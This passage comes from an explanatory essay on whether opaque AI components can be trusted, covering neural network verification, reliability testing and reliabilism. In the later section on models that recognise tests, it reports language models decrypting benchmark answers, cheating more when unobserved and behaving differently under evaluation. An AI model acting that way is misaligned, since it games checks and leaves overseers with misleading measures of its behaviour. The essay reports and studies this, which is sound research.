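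Even a complete account of how a component works would not establish how reliable it is. In the formula for λ, the share of inputs that a network misclassifies, a perfect understanding of the driving network would provide I(x), whether it misclassifies each image, but not Op(x), how likely each image is. For example, an engineer who knew exactly which rainy scenes the network misclassifies would still have to find out how often it rains where the car is sold.

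## What formal verification of neural networks proves

Engineers can prove how a network will behave without understanding how it works. The compact proofs described above started from an explanation of the network's mechanism, but most verification programs need only the weights and a specification. They calculate limits on what the network can output for a whole set of inputs at once.

Researchers often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. They care about it because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network give a completely different answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for networks that sort inputs into classes. Such a network is robust at an input x* within a radius ε if it gives the same class to every input x for which

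‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

For images, the distance ‖x − x*‖ is usually the largest change to any one pixel value. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value go up or down by up to 2. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can take up to five levels, which gives about 10^2,147 slightly different photographs. A proof of robustness covers all of them, which is far more than anyone could test.

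### A network small enough to verify by hand

A very small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Its output y is h₁ + h₂. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest way to try to prove this is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

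- x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, and so is x₂ − x₁.
- h₁ is between 0 and 1, and so is h₂.
- y is therefore between 0 and 2.

Since 2 is more than 1.5, the attempt fails. But y can't reach 2, because x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. The method did not account for this because it treated the two hidden units as independent.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the specification. The proof doesn't require knowing that the network computes the distance between its inputs.

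In this method, called branch and bound, a verifier calculates bounds, splits any case in which they are too loose to prove the specification, and repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for which y is 1.

The best verifiers also use tighter bounds than intervals. In linear bound propagation, a verifier encloses each hidden unit between straight lines. When z is between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both hidden units gives

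y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, so this proves the specification without splitting cases. However, the line doesn't fit the unit exactly, since at z = 0 it gives 0.5 while the unit gives 0. Such errors build up over many layers, and verifiers of larger networks usually have to split cases as well.

### Why verification can take so long

A ReLU is a unit that computes max(0, z), so it is either on (it outputs z) or off (it outputs zero). Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the specification is easy to check. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually because one bound can settle many combinations at once.

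No known method can quickly decide, for every ReLU network, whether it has a counterexample. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. A fast method for it could therefore also be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method, such as deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that makes the connection clear. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, turned logical formulas into networks. In a simplified version, each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and the condition "A or B or not C" becomes the unit

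max(0, C − A − B)

This unit outputs 1 if the condition is false, which happens only when C is true and the other two are false. Otherwise it outputs 0. With one unit for each condition, the outputs sum to 0 exactly when every condition is true. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast method for determining whether the sum can be 0 would therefore also solve the logical puzzle quickly.

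The NP-completeness of verification is a less severe limit than Turing's result about programs. The units of a ReLU network have a finite number of on-off combinations, so a verifier can always reach an answer given enough time. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest networks, and many others are much easier to verify.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, which is why the attempt to prove a limit of 1.5 failed. Adding case splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time. Szász and colleagues point out that a program can also be complete without being sound. For example, it might search for counterexamples and report the network as safe if it finds none. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may approve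 a dangerous network, while the risk with an incomplete one is that it may hold back a good network.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2026, 13 tools competed in the main track on 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools all used this approach, as in the previous year.

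| Tool | Place | Problems solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | none recorded |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | none recorded |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,991 | none recorded |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 7 | 2,048 | none recorded |
| n2v | 8 | 1,677 | none recorded |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
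| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems, but that is a poor guide to how well verification would work on a network used in industry, because the people who propose the problems choose networks and time limits with current tools in mind. Even SuperSimple, which its developer deliberately kept basic, solved 46%.

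The error counts in the last column also need careful interpretation. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so most of its 955 errors may not be false proofs. SobolBox sometimes reports a property as true because a search found no violation, and its developer calls these results unsound. The organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the right answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool with no recorded errors may still have made some.

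The competition's best-known networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for different advisories. One specification requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify the networks, some problems took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

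Proofs about these networks contradict the second premise of the opacity argument, that opaque systems cannot be verified. Each proof covers a range of situations without requiring an explanation of why the weights work.

Proofs are harder to get for networks that recognize images. Researchers report certified accuracy for these networks, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the competition has a standard accuracy of 83.54% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at a radius of 2/255. Part of the gap comes from the 6.58% of photographs on which the verifier ran out of time. The rest, about 11%, are photographs that the network classifies correctly but gets wrong when they are slightly altered, so a faster verifier would not certify them.

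The network's designers had trained it to be robust, which lowered its accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of the same photographs correctly. The loss of accuracy grows with the radius. At 8/255, a network of the same design has a standard accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

Konstantin Kaulen, who supplied these networks, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 such tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 (5%), but the rate was 14% for one of the wider networks. He considers verification time a growing obstacle to progress on certified networks.

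Certified accuracy does not measure reliability. A photograph counts as a failure if any variation within the radius would change the network's answer, even one that a camera would never produce. The measure also leaves out larger changes that are common in camera images. For example, rain on the lens of the driving controller's camera would change many pixel values by far more than 2.

### Trusting a verifier that an AI wrote

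Vibecheck, the runner-up, is largely the work of an AI. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They call it "vibe-coded", which means created by telling an AI what you want instead of writing the code yourself. The tool combines several established methods with a version of branch and bound that they think may be new.

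Users of such a tool can't assume that some programmer understands every part of it, but they can look at its record. Vibecheck proved 1,947 properties in the main track, and no other tool refuted any of them. The competition also included problems designed to expose unsound verifiers. One set hides counterexamples that standard searches are likely to miss, and another consists of Manino's logical formulas, half of which he knew had no solution. Vibecheck did better on this measure than several much older tools.

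These tests are good evidence that Vibecheck is usually right, but they could miss a rare bug that produces a false proof about the one network that matters to a car manufacturer.

Another approach is to have the verifier supply evidence for each answer. Verifiers already do this when a specification is false, by returning a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) points out that verifiers usually give no evidence when they report that no counterexample exists.

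They had verifiers record the cases into which they split a problem. For the two-unit network above, the record would list two cases, x₁ − x₂ at least 0 and x₁ − x₂ below 0. A separate program, the checker, then has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that no input in any of them breaks the specification. In an example from the paper, a network has four hidden units and the record lists four cases:

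- unit 4 is off
- unit 4 is on and unit 2 is off
- units 4 and 2 are on and unit 1 is off
- units 4, 2 and 1 are all on

There are 16 combinations of on and off, and the first case covers eight of them. For each case, the checker uses a standard optimization program to check whether any input fits the case and violates the specification. If such an input might exist, the checker rejects the proof.

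The checker has about 800 lines of code, while leading verifiers have about 20,000. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports tests on 400 problems involving 16 networks, the largest with several thousand units and millions of weights. With a checker like this, a bug in the verifier can't get a false proof accepted, whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. The bug may still waste time or produce a proof that fails the check.

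People still have to trust the checker. This one relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimization program that might contain errors, although users could guard against these by running several such programs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for another verifier, Marabou, written in a language that doubles as a proof assistant, and proves that the checker itself is correct.

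*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proofs take up a lot of memory and that verifiers must switch off some time-saving techniques to produce them. A method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by 37% to 82% on average. Counterexamples are always short because they are just inputs, but there may be a limit to how far proofs of safety can be shortened. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that a method that always produced short proofs of safety would settle a major open question in computer science in the way most experts think unlikely. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organisers describe this as a long-term goal, so Vibecheck took second place without having to supply any.

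### The network in the car rounds its numbers

Even a perfectly checked proof is usually about a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a deployed network, such as one in a car, runs on a chip that rounds. Szász and colleagues argue that these are different mathematical objects, and that current verifiers prove properties of the real-number function rather than the deployed network.

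Rounding matters because it makes the result of an addition depend on the order. The standard 64-bit format for numbers keeps 53 binary digits. It can store 2^53, which is about 9 quadrillion, but not 2^53 + 1. A computer that works from left to right and rounds down therefore gets

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the 1 disappears when the computer adds it to the large number. A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and graphics processors split up this work and can add the products in a different order on each run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

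Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can still be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behavior depends on the machine that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since it would only describe the real-number network more exactly.

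These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs very little, so it matters only when two classes have almost the same score. Rounding could never turn the 1 in the worked example into 1.5. The finding should worry a car manufacturer more if it buys its network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust than if it trains its own.

VNN-COMP's organisers found that, in borderline cases, the same input can be a counterexample on one computer but not on another. In 2026 they ran every supposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, they accepted the counterexample but did not use it to penalise tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that this makes the competition repeatable but does not settle which answer is right.

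Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, in which every number has the same number of digits after the point. Adding such numbers is like adding whole numbers of cents, so the order makes no difference as long as the total isn't too large to store. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can take into account. The manufacturer would have to run the fixed-point network in the car, since a proof about it wouldn't apply to a version that uses ordinary rounding.

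### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Engineers can write specifications for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of these values. The driving controller has no such specification, because writing one would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Local robustness avoids this problem by relying on a person's judgement. Someone labels one image "pedestrian", and the specification applies that label to every image within the radius. This is safe for a small radius, but it leaves out almost every image the car will encounter. A network can also be robust without being correct. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust at any radius because it always gives the same answer.

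Some specifications in VNN-COMP describe changes that could happen to a real camera. In MetaRoom, a set of problems about recognizing objects indoors, the verifier checks whether a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. This is closer to what an engineer cares about, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another set, the verifier checks whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object after small changes to the image.

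A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define the images. In one set of problems, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle ahead on the road from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four for the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that, for small ranges of the five numbers, the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

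The specification is now stated in metres, which people understand. But the proof covers only the pictures this generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a vehicle at night with one headlight out, the proof doesn't apply to such a vehicle. Someone also has to test whether a picture it draws for 20 metres really looks like a vehicle 20 metres away.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this kind of mismatch between what people mean and the numbers a network receives. The gap also affects proofs about whole hybrid systems, including the driving controller.

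### Language models

A similar problem arises with text, because a language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. VNN-COMP includes two small networks that classify sentences by their embeddings. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the specification takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings, and requires the network to give the same answer for every point in the box. Most of these points don't correspond to any sentence, and a sentence whose embedding falls inside the box may not have the right meaning. The networks have about 4,000 weights each and could at most act as filters for a larger model.

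Verifying the language model itself is much harder. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, allows about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Verifiers therefore have to rely on bounds, as they do for images, but transformers contain operations for which good bounds are difficult to find. Because of this difficulty, the α,β-CROWN team used only two and three layers in the two image-recognizing transformers it contributed to the competition.

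*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. For 40% of 50 samples, the method certified that the model would still predict the same next token if every number in the embeddings changed by up to 0.002, a much smaller change than replacing a word. It had certified 54% with a smaller safety factor, but tests showed that some certificates were wrong. After the estimated error was doubled, no certificates were wrong in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Choosing a safety factor by testing may well be sensible engineering, but it doesn't give the kind of proof that a sound verifier does.

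Researchers have verified separate parts of larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved bounds on how much feature dictionaries, and similar stand-ins used in interpretability research, can differ from the layers they describe. They did this for single layers of several models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. They state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, partly because the bounds become so loose over successive layers that they exclude almost nothing.

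One plan is to verify each block of layers separately, assuming that its inputs fall within a certain range. If every block's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next block, the separate proofs combine into one proof about the whole model. So far, this condition has not been met. At one layer of GPT-2, the assumed range is about five times too small.

A better verifier cannot prove a property that the network lacks. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed a language model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways. "Always predict the same next token" is therefore a poor specification for a language model, but nobody has a formal definition of "always give a reasonable answer" to replace it.

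Researchers are working on several of these obstacles. *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, looks for better shapes to enclose the values inside large GPT models. Memory is another obstacle, because standard verifiers must fit all their calculations onto one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split the work over several processors. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores translating transformers into much simpler machines that computer scientists already know how to analyse.

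Long texts are another obstacle, because verification normally takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) avoids this for some state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size list of numbers. With one type of certificate, the proof takes the same amount of computation however many times a passage is repeated before the text to be classified, even if each copy has different small changes. The models are small, and Xie and Alanwar note that the certificates apply to the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, not to a deployed one that rounds to 32 bits.

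*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee a limit on the probability that a model does something unsafe, rather than to prove that it never does. It argues that earlier estimates of rare behaviour in language models had no guarantee of accuracy.

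## Measuring reliability by testing from the outside

An engineer can put an upper limit on a component's failure rate without looking inside it. She runs the component on inputs like those it will receive in use, checks every output, and calculates the limit from the number of tests and failures. The calculation is the same for a neural network and a symbolic program. If this method works, the third premise of the opacity argument is wrong, because testing would justify a claim about reliability without understanding or verification.

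### How many tests it takes

Suppose that each test of the driving controller fails with the same probability p, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the others. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the chance of 2,995 passes in a row is just under 5%. So if the controller does pass 2,995 tests in a row, engineers claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. For other values of p, they need enough tests to satisfy

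(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

which means that n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this comes to about 3/p tests. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 4.7/p.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the controller is good enough.

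Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers such testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 10^−4, which takes 30,000 tests. Engineers have used it to assess the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Aircraft are much harder to assess this way, because a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of no more than about 10^−9 per flight hour. Rushby derives this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If a catastrophe could arise in 100 different ways, and none should happen in all that time, each way can have a probability of only about 10^−9 per hour.

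By the 3/p rule, showing that one component's failure rate is below 10^−9 per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the test to 34 years. Butler and Finelli make a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system has a 10^−9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, so it runs for an average of 10^10 hours before it fails. With ten copies on test, the first failure takes 10^9 hours on average, or about 114,000 years. A satisfactory test needs more evidence than a single failure, so it would take even longer.

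Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could reach the same level in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system whose programmers kept testing it and fixing the faults they found. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

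Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even if a company built ultra-reliable software, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. Better statistics wouldn't help, because the evidence wouldn't exist yet. They suggest designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

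### What earlier evidence adds

Assessors usually know something about a component before they test it. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. This gives a probability that the component meets the requirement. Many people mistake the 95% above for this probability.

With a prior that represents near-complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini find that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

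t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A more favourable prior raises these chances, but the assessor has to justify it. Justifying a whole distribution is hard, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the controller fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable answer. For tests without failures, Zhao and colleagues prove that this prior has only two possible failure rates. One is the engineering goal ε, and the other is just above the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. If θ is the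 assessor's initial confidence in the goal, the confidence after n passes is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With a goal of 0.0001, a limit of 0.001 and an initial confidence of 0.9, the numerator after 830 passes is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828, and the other term in the denominator is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. The confidence is therefore 0.828/0.872, or 95%. If the initial confidence were only 0.1, reaching 95% would take 5,710 passes, nearly twice as many as needed under the 3/p rule.

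The differences are just as large at realistic scales. The ordinary rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles when the initial confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people is 0.9, and 476 million when it is 0.1.

They suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Understanding and verification can therefore greatly reduce the testing a component needs. But an assessor who has neither can still use the 3/p rule if its assumptions hold.

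### Whether statistics applies to software errors

Symons and Horner argue in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* that nobody can generally know whether statistics applies to a program's errors. Statistical inference requires that the errors follow some probability distribution. A programmer could, perhaps by accident, change a well-behaved program by adding code whose errors follow no distribution. A finite sample of tests might miss this code without the tester ever knowing.

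In their 2019 paper on verification, Symons and Horner argue that the statistics engineers might gather by running software for a long time to measure its reliability describe only the behaviour people observed. Because testing reaches so few of the software's paths, they see no justification for drawing conclusions about the errors in the software itself.

This overlooks that the randomness comes from the inputs. Rushby points out that a software fault always causes a failure when the circumstances that trigger it arise, but those circumstances have a probability. Butler and Finelli make the same point about programs that receive a random stream of inputs. In the formula for λ, the share of inputs that a network misclassifies, I(x) is fixed, however irregular it is. If a tester draws x at random from the operational profile, the probability of a failure is λ, so the tester can estimate λ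 without knowing how the network classifies inputs. This probability is always defined because a digital component has a finite number of possible inputs.

This reasoning holds despite the hidden bad code. If 1% of demands reach that code and all of them fail, the chance that 2,995 random tests miss it is less than one in a trillion. If only one demand in a million reaches it, the tests will almost certainly miss it, but it adds at most one in a million to the failure rate.

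Part of the objection still holds, because the tests give an upper bound on how often the component fails in use but don't reveal how many faults it has or where they are. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so a system can have many faults and still be reliable. The tester must also draw the inputs at random from the right profile. If the program keeps information from earlier inputs, each test has to be a whole run, such as a complete drive, because a failure may depend on what happened an hour before.

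### How AI components break the assumptions

The profile often changes after deployment. The network misclassifies about one image in 5,000 in a dry town and one in 330 in a wet one. In the dry town, it has a 55% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row, which would support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000. In the wet town, its error rate is about three times that limit. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Deployment itself can also change the profile. For example, pedestrians who learn that self-driving cars always stop may start walking out in front of them.

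Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a move to a new city would require. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death in the first city. If the company is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million more miles there. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than it drove in the first city, despite its good evidence of the car's safety there.

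Failures also tend to cluster. At 30 frames a second, 2,995 images cover 100 seconds of driving, and 100 seconds on a sunny road provide almost no evidence about how the controller performs in rain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make estimates extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for correlation by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. If this is 0.9 and the overall failure rate is 0.001, failures come in batches of about ten. A controller at the limit would then pass 2,995 tests in a row about 74% of the time rather than 5%, and the tester would need about 30,000 passes for the same confidence.

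Someone also has to judge whether each output was a failure. If the grader overlooks half the failures, 2,995 passes show only that the controller fails on fewer than one demand in 500. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't. Assessors have to reconstruct this from recorded data, and the paper's calculations don't allow for mistakes in these judgements.

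A failure log that doesn't record the type of failure can be dangerous. Suppose an assessor is confident that the monitor is accurate, but has no evidence about whether its rare failures would be needless braking or missed dangers. The monitor then brakes needlessly once. Someone with the same evidence could have believed that an accurate monitor would never brake needlessly, and would now conclude that this one is inaccurate. The confidence that conservative inference can guarantee therefore falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records only "failure", the same method lets confidence recover.

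Language models can defeat a grader in other ways. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. A grader that only compares answers would mark these answers correct, even though the model did not find the information by searching for it.

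Updating a neural network by retraining it can change every weight, so tests of the old network may not apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures can show a fix was harmless. Zhao and colleagues' figures for the second city apply equally to a second version of the software.

Finally, a failure rate measured on random inputs doesn't predict how often a component will fail under attack, because an adversary can choose inputs that make it fail. A pattern that causes a failure might appear by chance in only one image in a trillion, but if someone prints it on a road sign, it will appear in every image of that sign.

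### Models that recognize tests

Some language models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently. Running more tests doesn't correct this, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, explains that a model's behavior in tests can be better or worse than its behavior in real use. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

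Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the model came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

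A smaller experiment found a large effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An assessor who used the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five, and tests of Fable 5.1 would have given little indication of this. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since "measuring agent behaviour" hints at the purpose of the test.

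Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. But the Fable results suggest that assessors shouldn't rely on this for newer models.

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used three measures of how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test. In simulated deployments, the rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic, while the rates in traditional handcrafted tests were substantially higher. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a limit of this approach. Many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give these models,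 so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are.

### Where knowledge of the internals would help

Knowledge of a component's internals is most useful against adversaries, because it can be used to prove robustness for every input in a given set, including those an adversary chooses. For images, these sets are still small.

Looking inside the network can help a little when the profile changes. If testers measure the error rates by day and on rainy nights separately, they can recalculate λ for any town from its weather without looking inside. But they have to know that rain matters, and looking inside may reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, as the maps did with the snow behind the wolves. Knowing what causes failures can also show which inputs are likely to fail together, though testers can reduce clustering without this knowledge by spreading the tests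 over many separate drives.

After an update, engineers can rerun a proof on the new weights, which may be much quicker than repeating millions of miles of driving. The proof would still cover only the properties in its specification. Knowing the driving controller's internals helps least with grading its performance, because the grader needs to know whether there was actually a pedestrian on the road.

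If a model can recognize tests, examining its internal activity could provide evidence that its outputs don't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes of six models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time. Like other probe results, this doesn't show that the models act on the information.

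*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal readouts linking awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor needs to know the size and direction of the change to correct a failure rate measured in tests.

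Researchers can estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects the results by removing that awareness and running the test again, as Anthropic did in its staged blackmail test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites other experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions.

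## Whether a reliable track record can replace transparency

Passing thousands of tests can support a claim about how often a component fails, but whether people who can't follow how it works are justified in believing one of its outputs, such as that there is no pedestrian ahead, is a separate question. Computational reliabilists think such a belief can be justified, provided the component is reliable. They adapted this view from an older theory about human beliefs.

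### From human beliefs to computer outputs

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory called process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there because eyesight usually works in such conditions, even if she knows no optics. Being right once by luck is not enough. Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine, which is likely to follow one good cup with another.

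Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable. Norman has no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. The simple form of Goldman's theory implies that this belief is justified. BonJour considers it irrational, because Norman has no more reason to accept it than he would have to accept a hunch. An employee who believes whatever a program tells her, without asking whether it works, is in the same position even if the program is reliable.

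Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations but add a requirement that addresses Norman's case. A researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results without surveying its steps, but if she thinks that her method is reliable, she must be able to give reasons. Norman could meet this requirement by keeping score. If he wrote down 3,000 hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found them all correct, he would have good grounds for believing the next one, even without knowing where it came from. This seems right, because he had at first lacked evidence that his power worked, and an explanation of it would have been only one way to get that evidence.

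Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which include comparing a program's results with known solutions and with measurements
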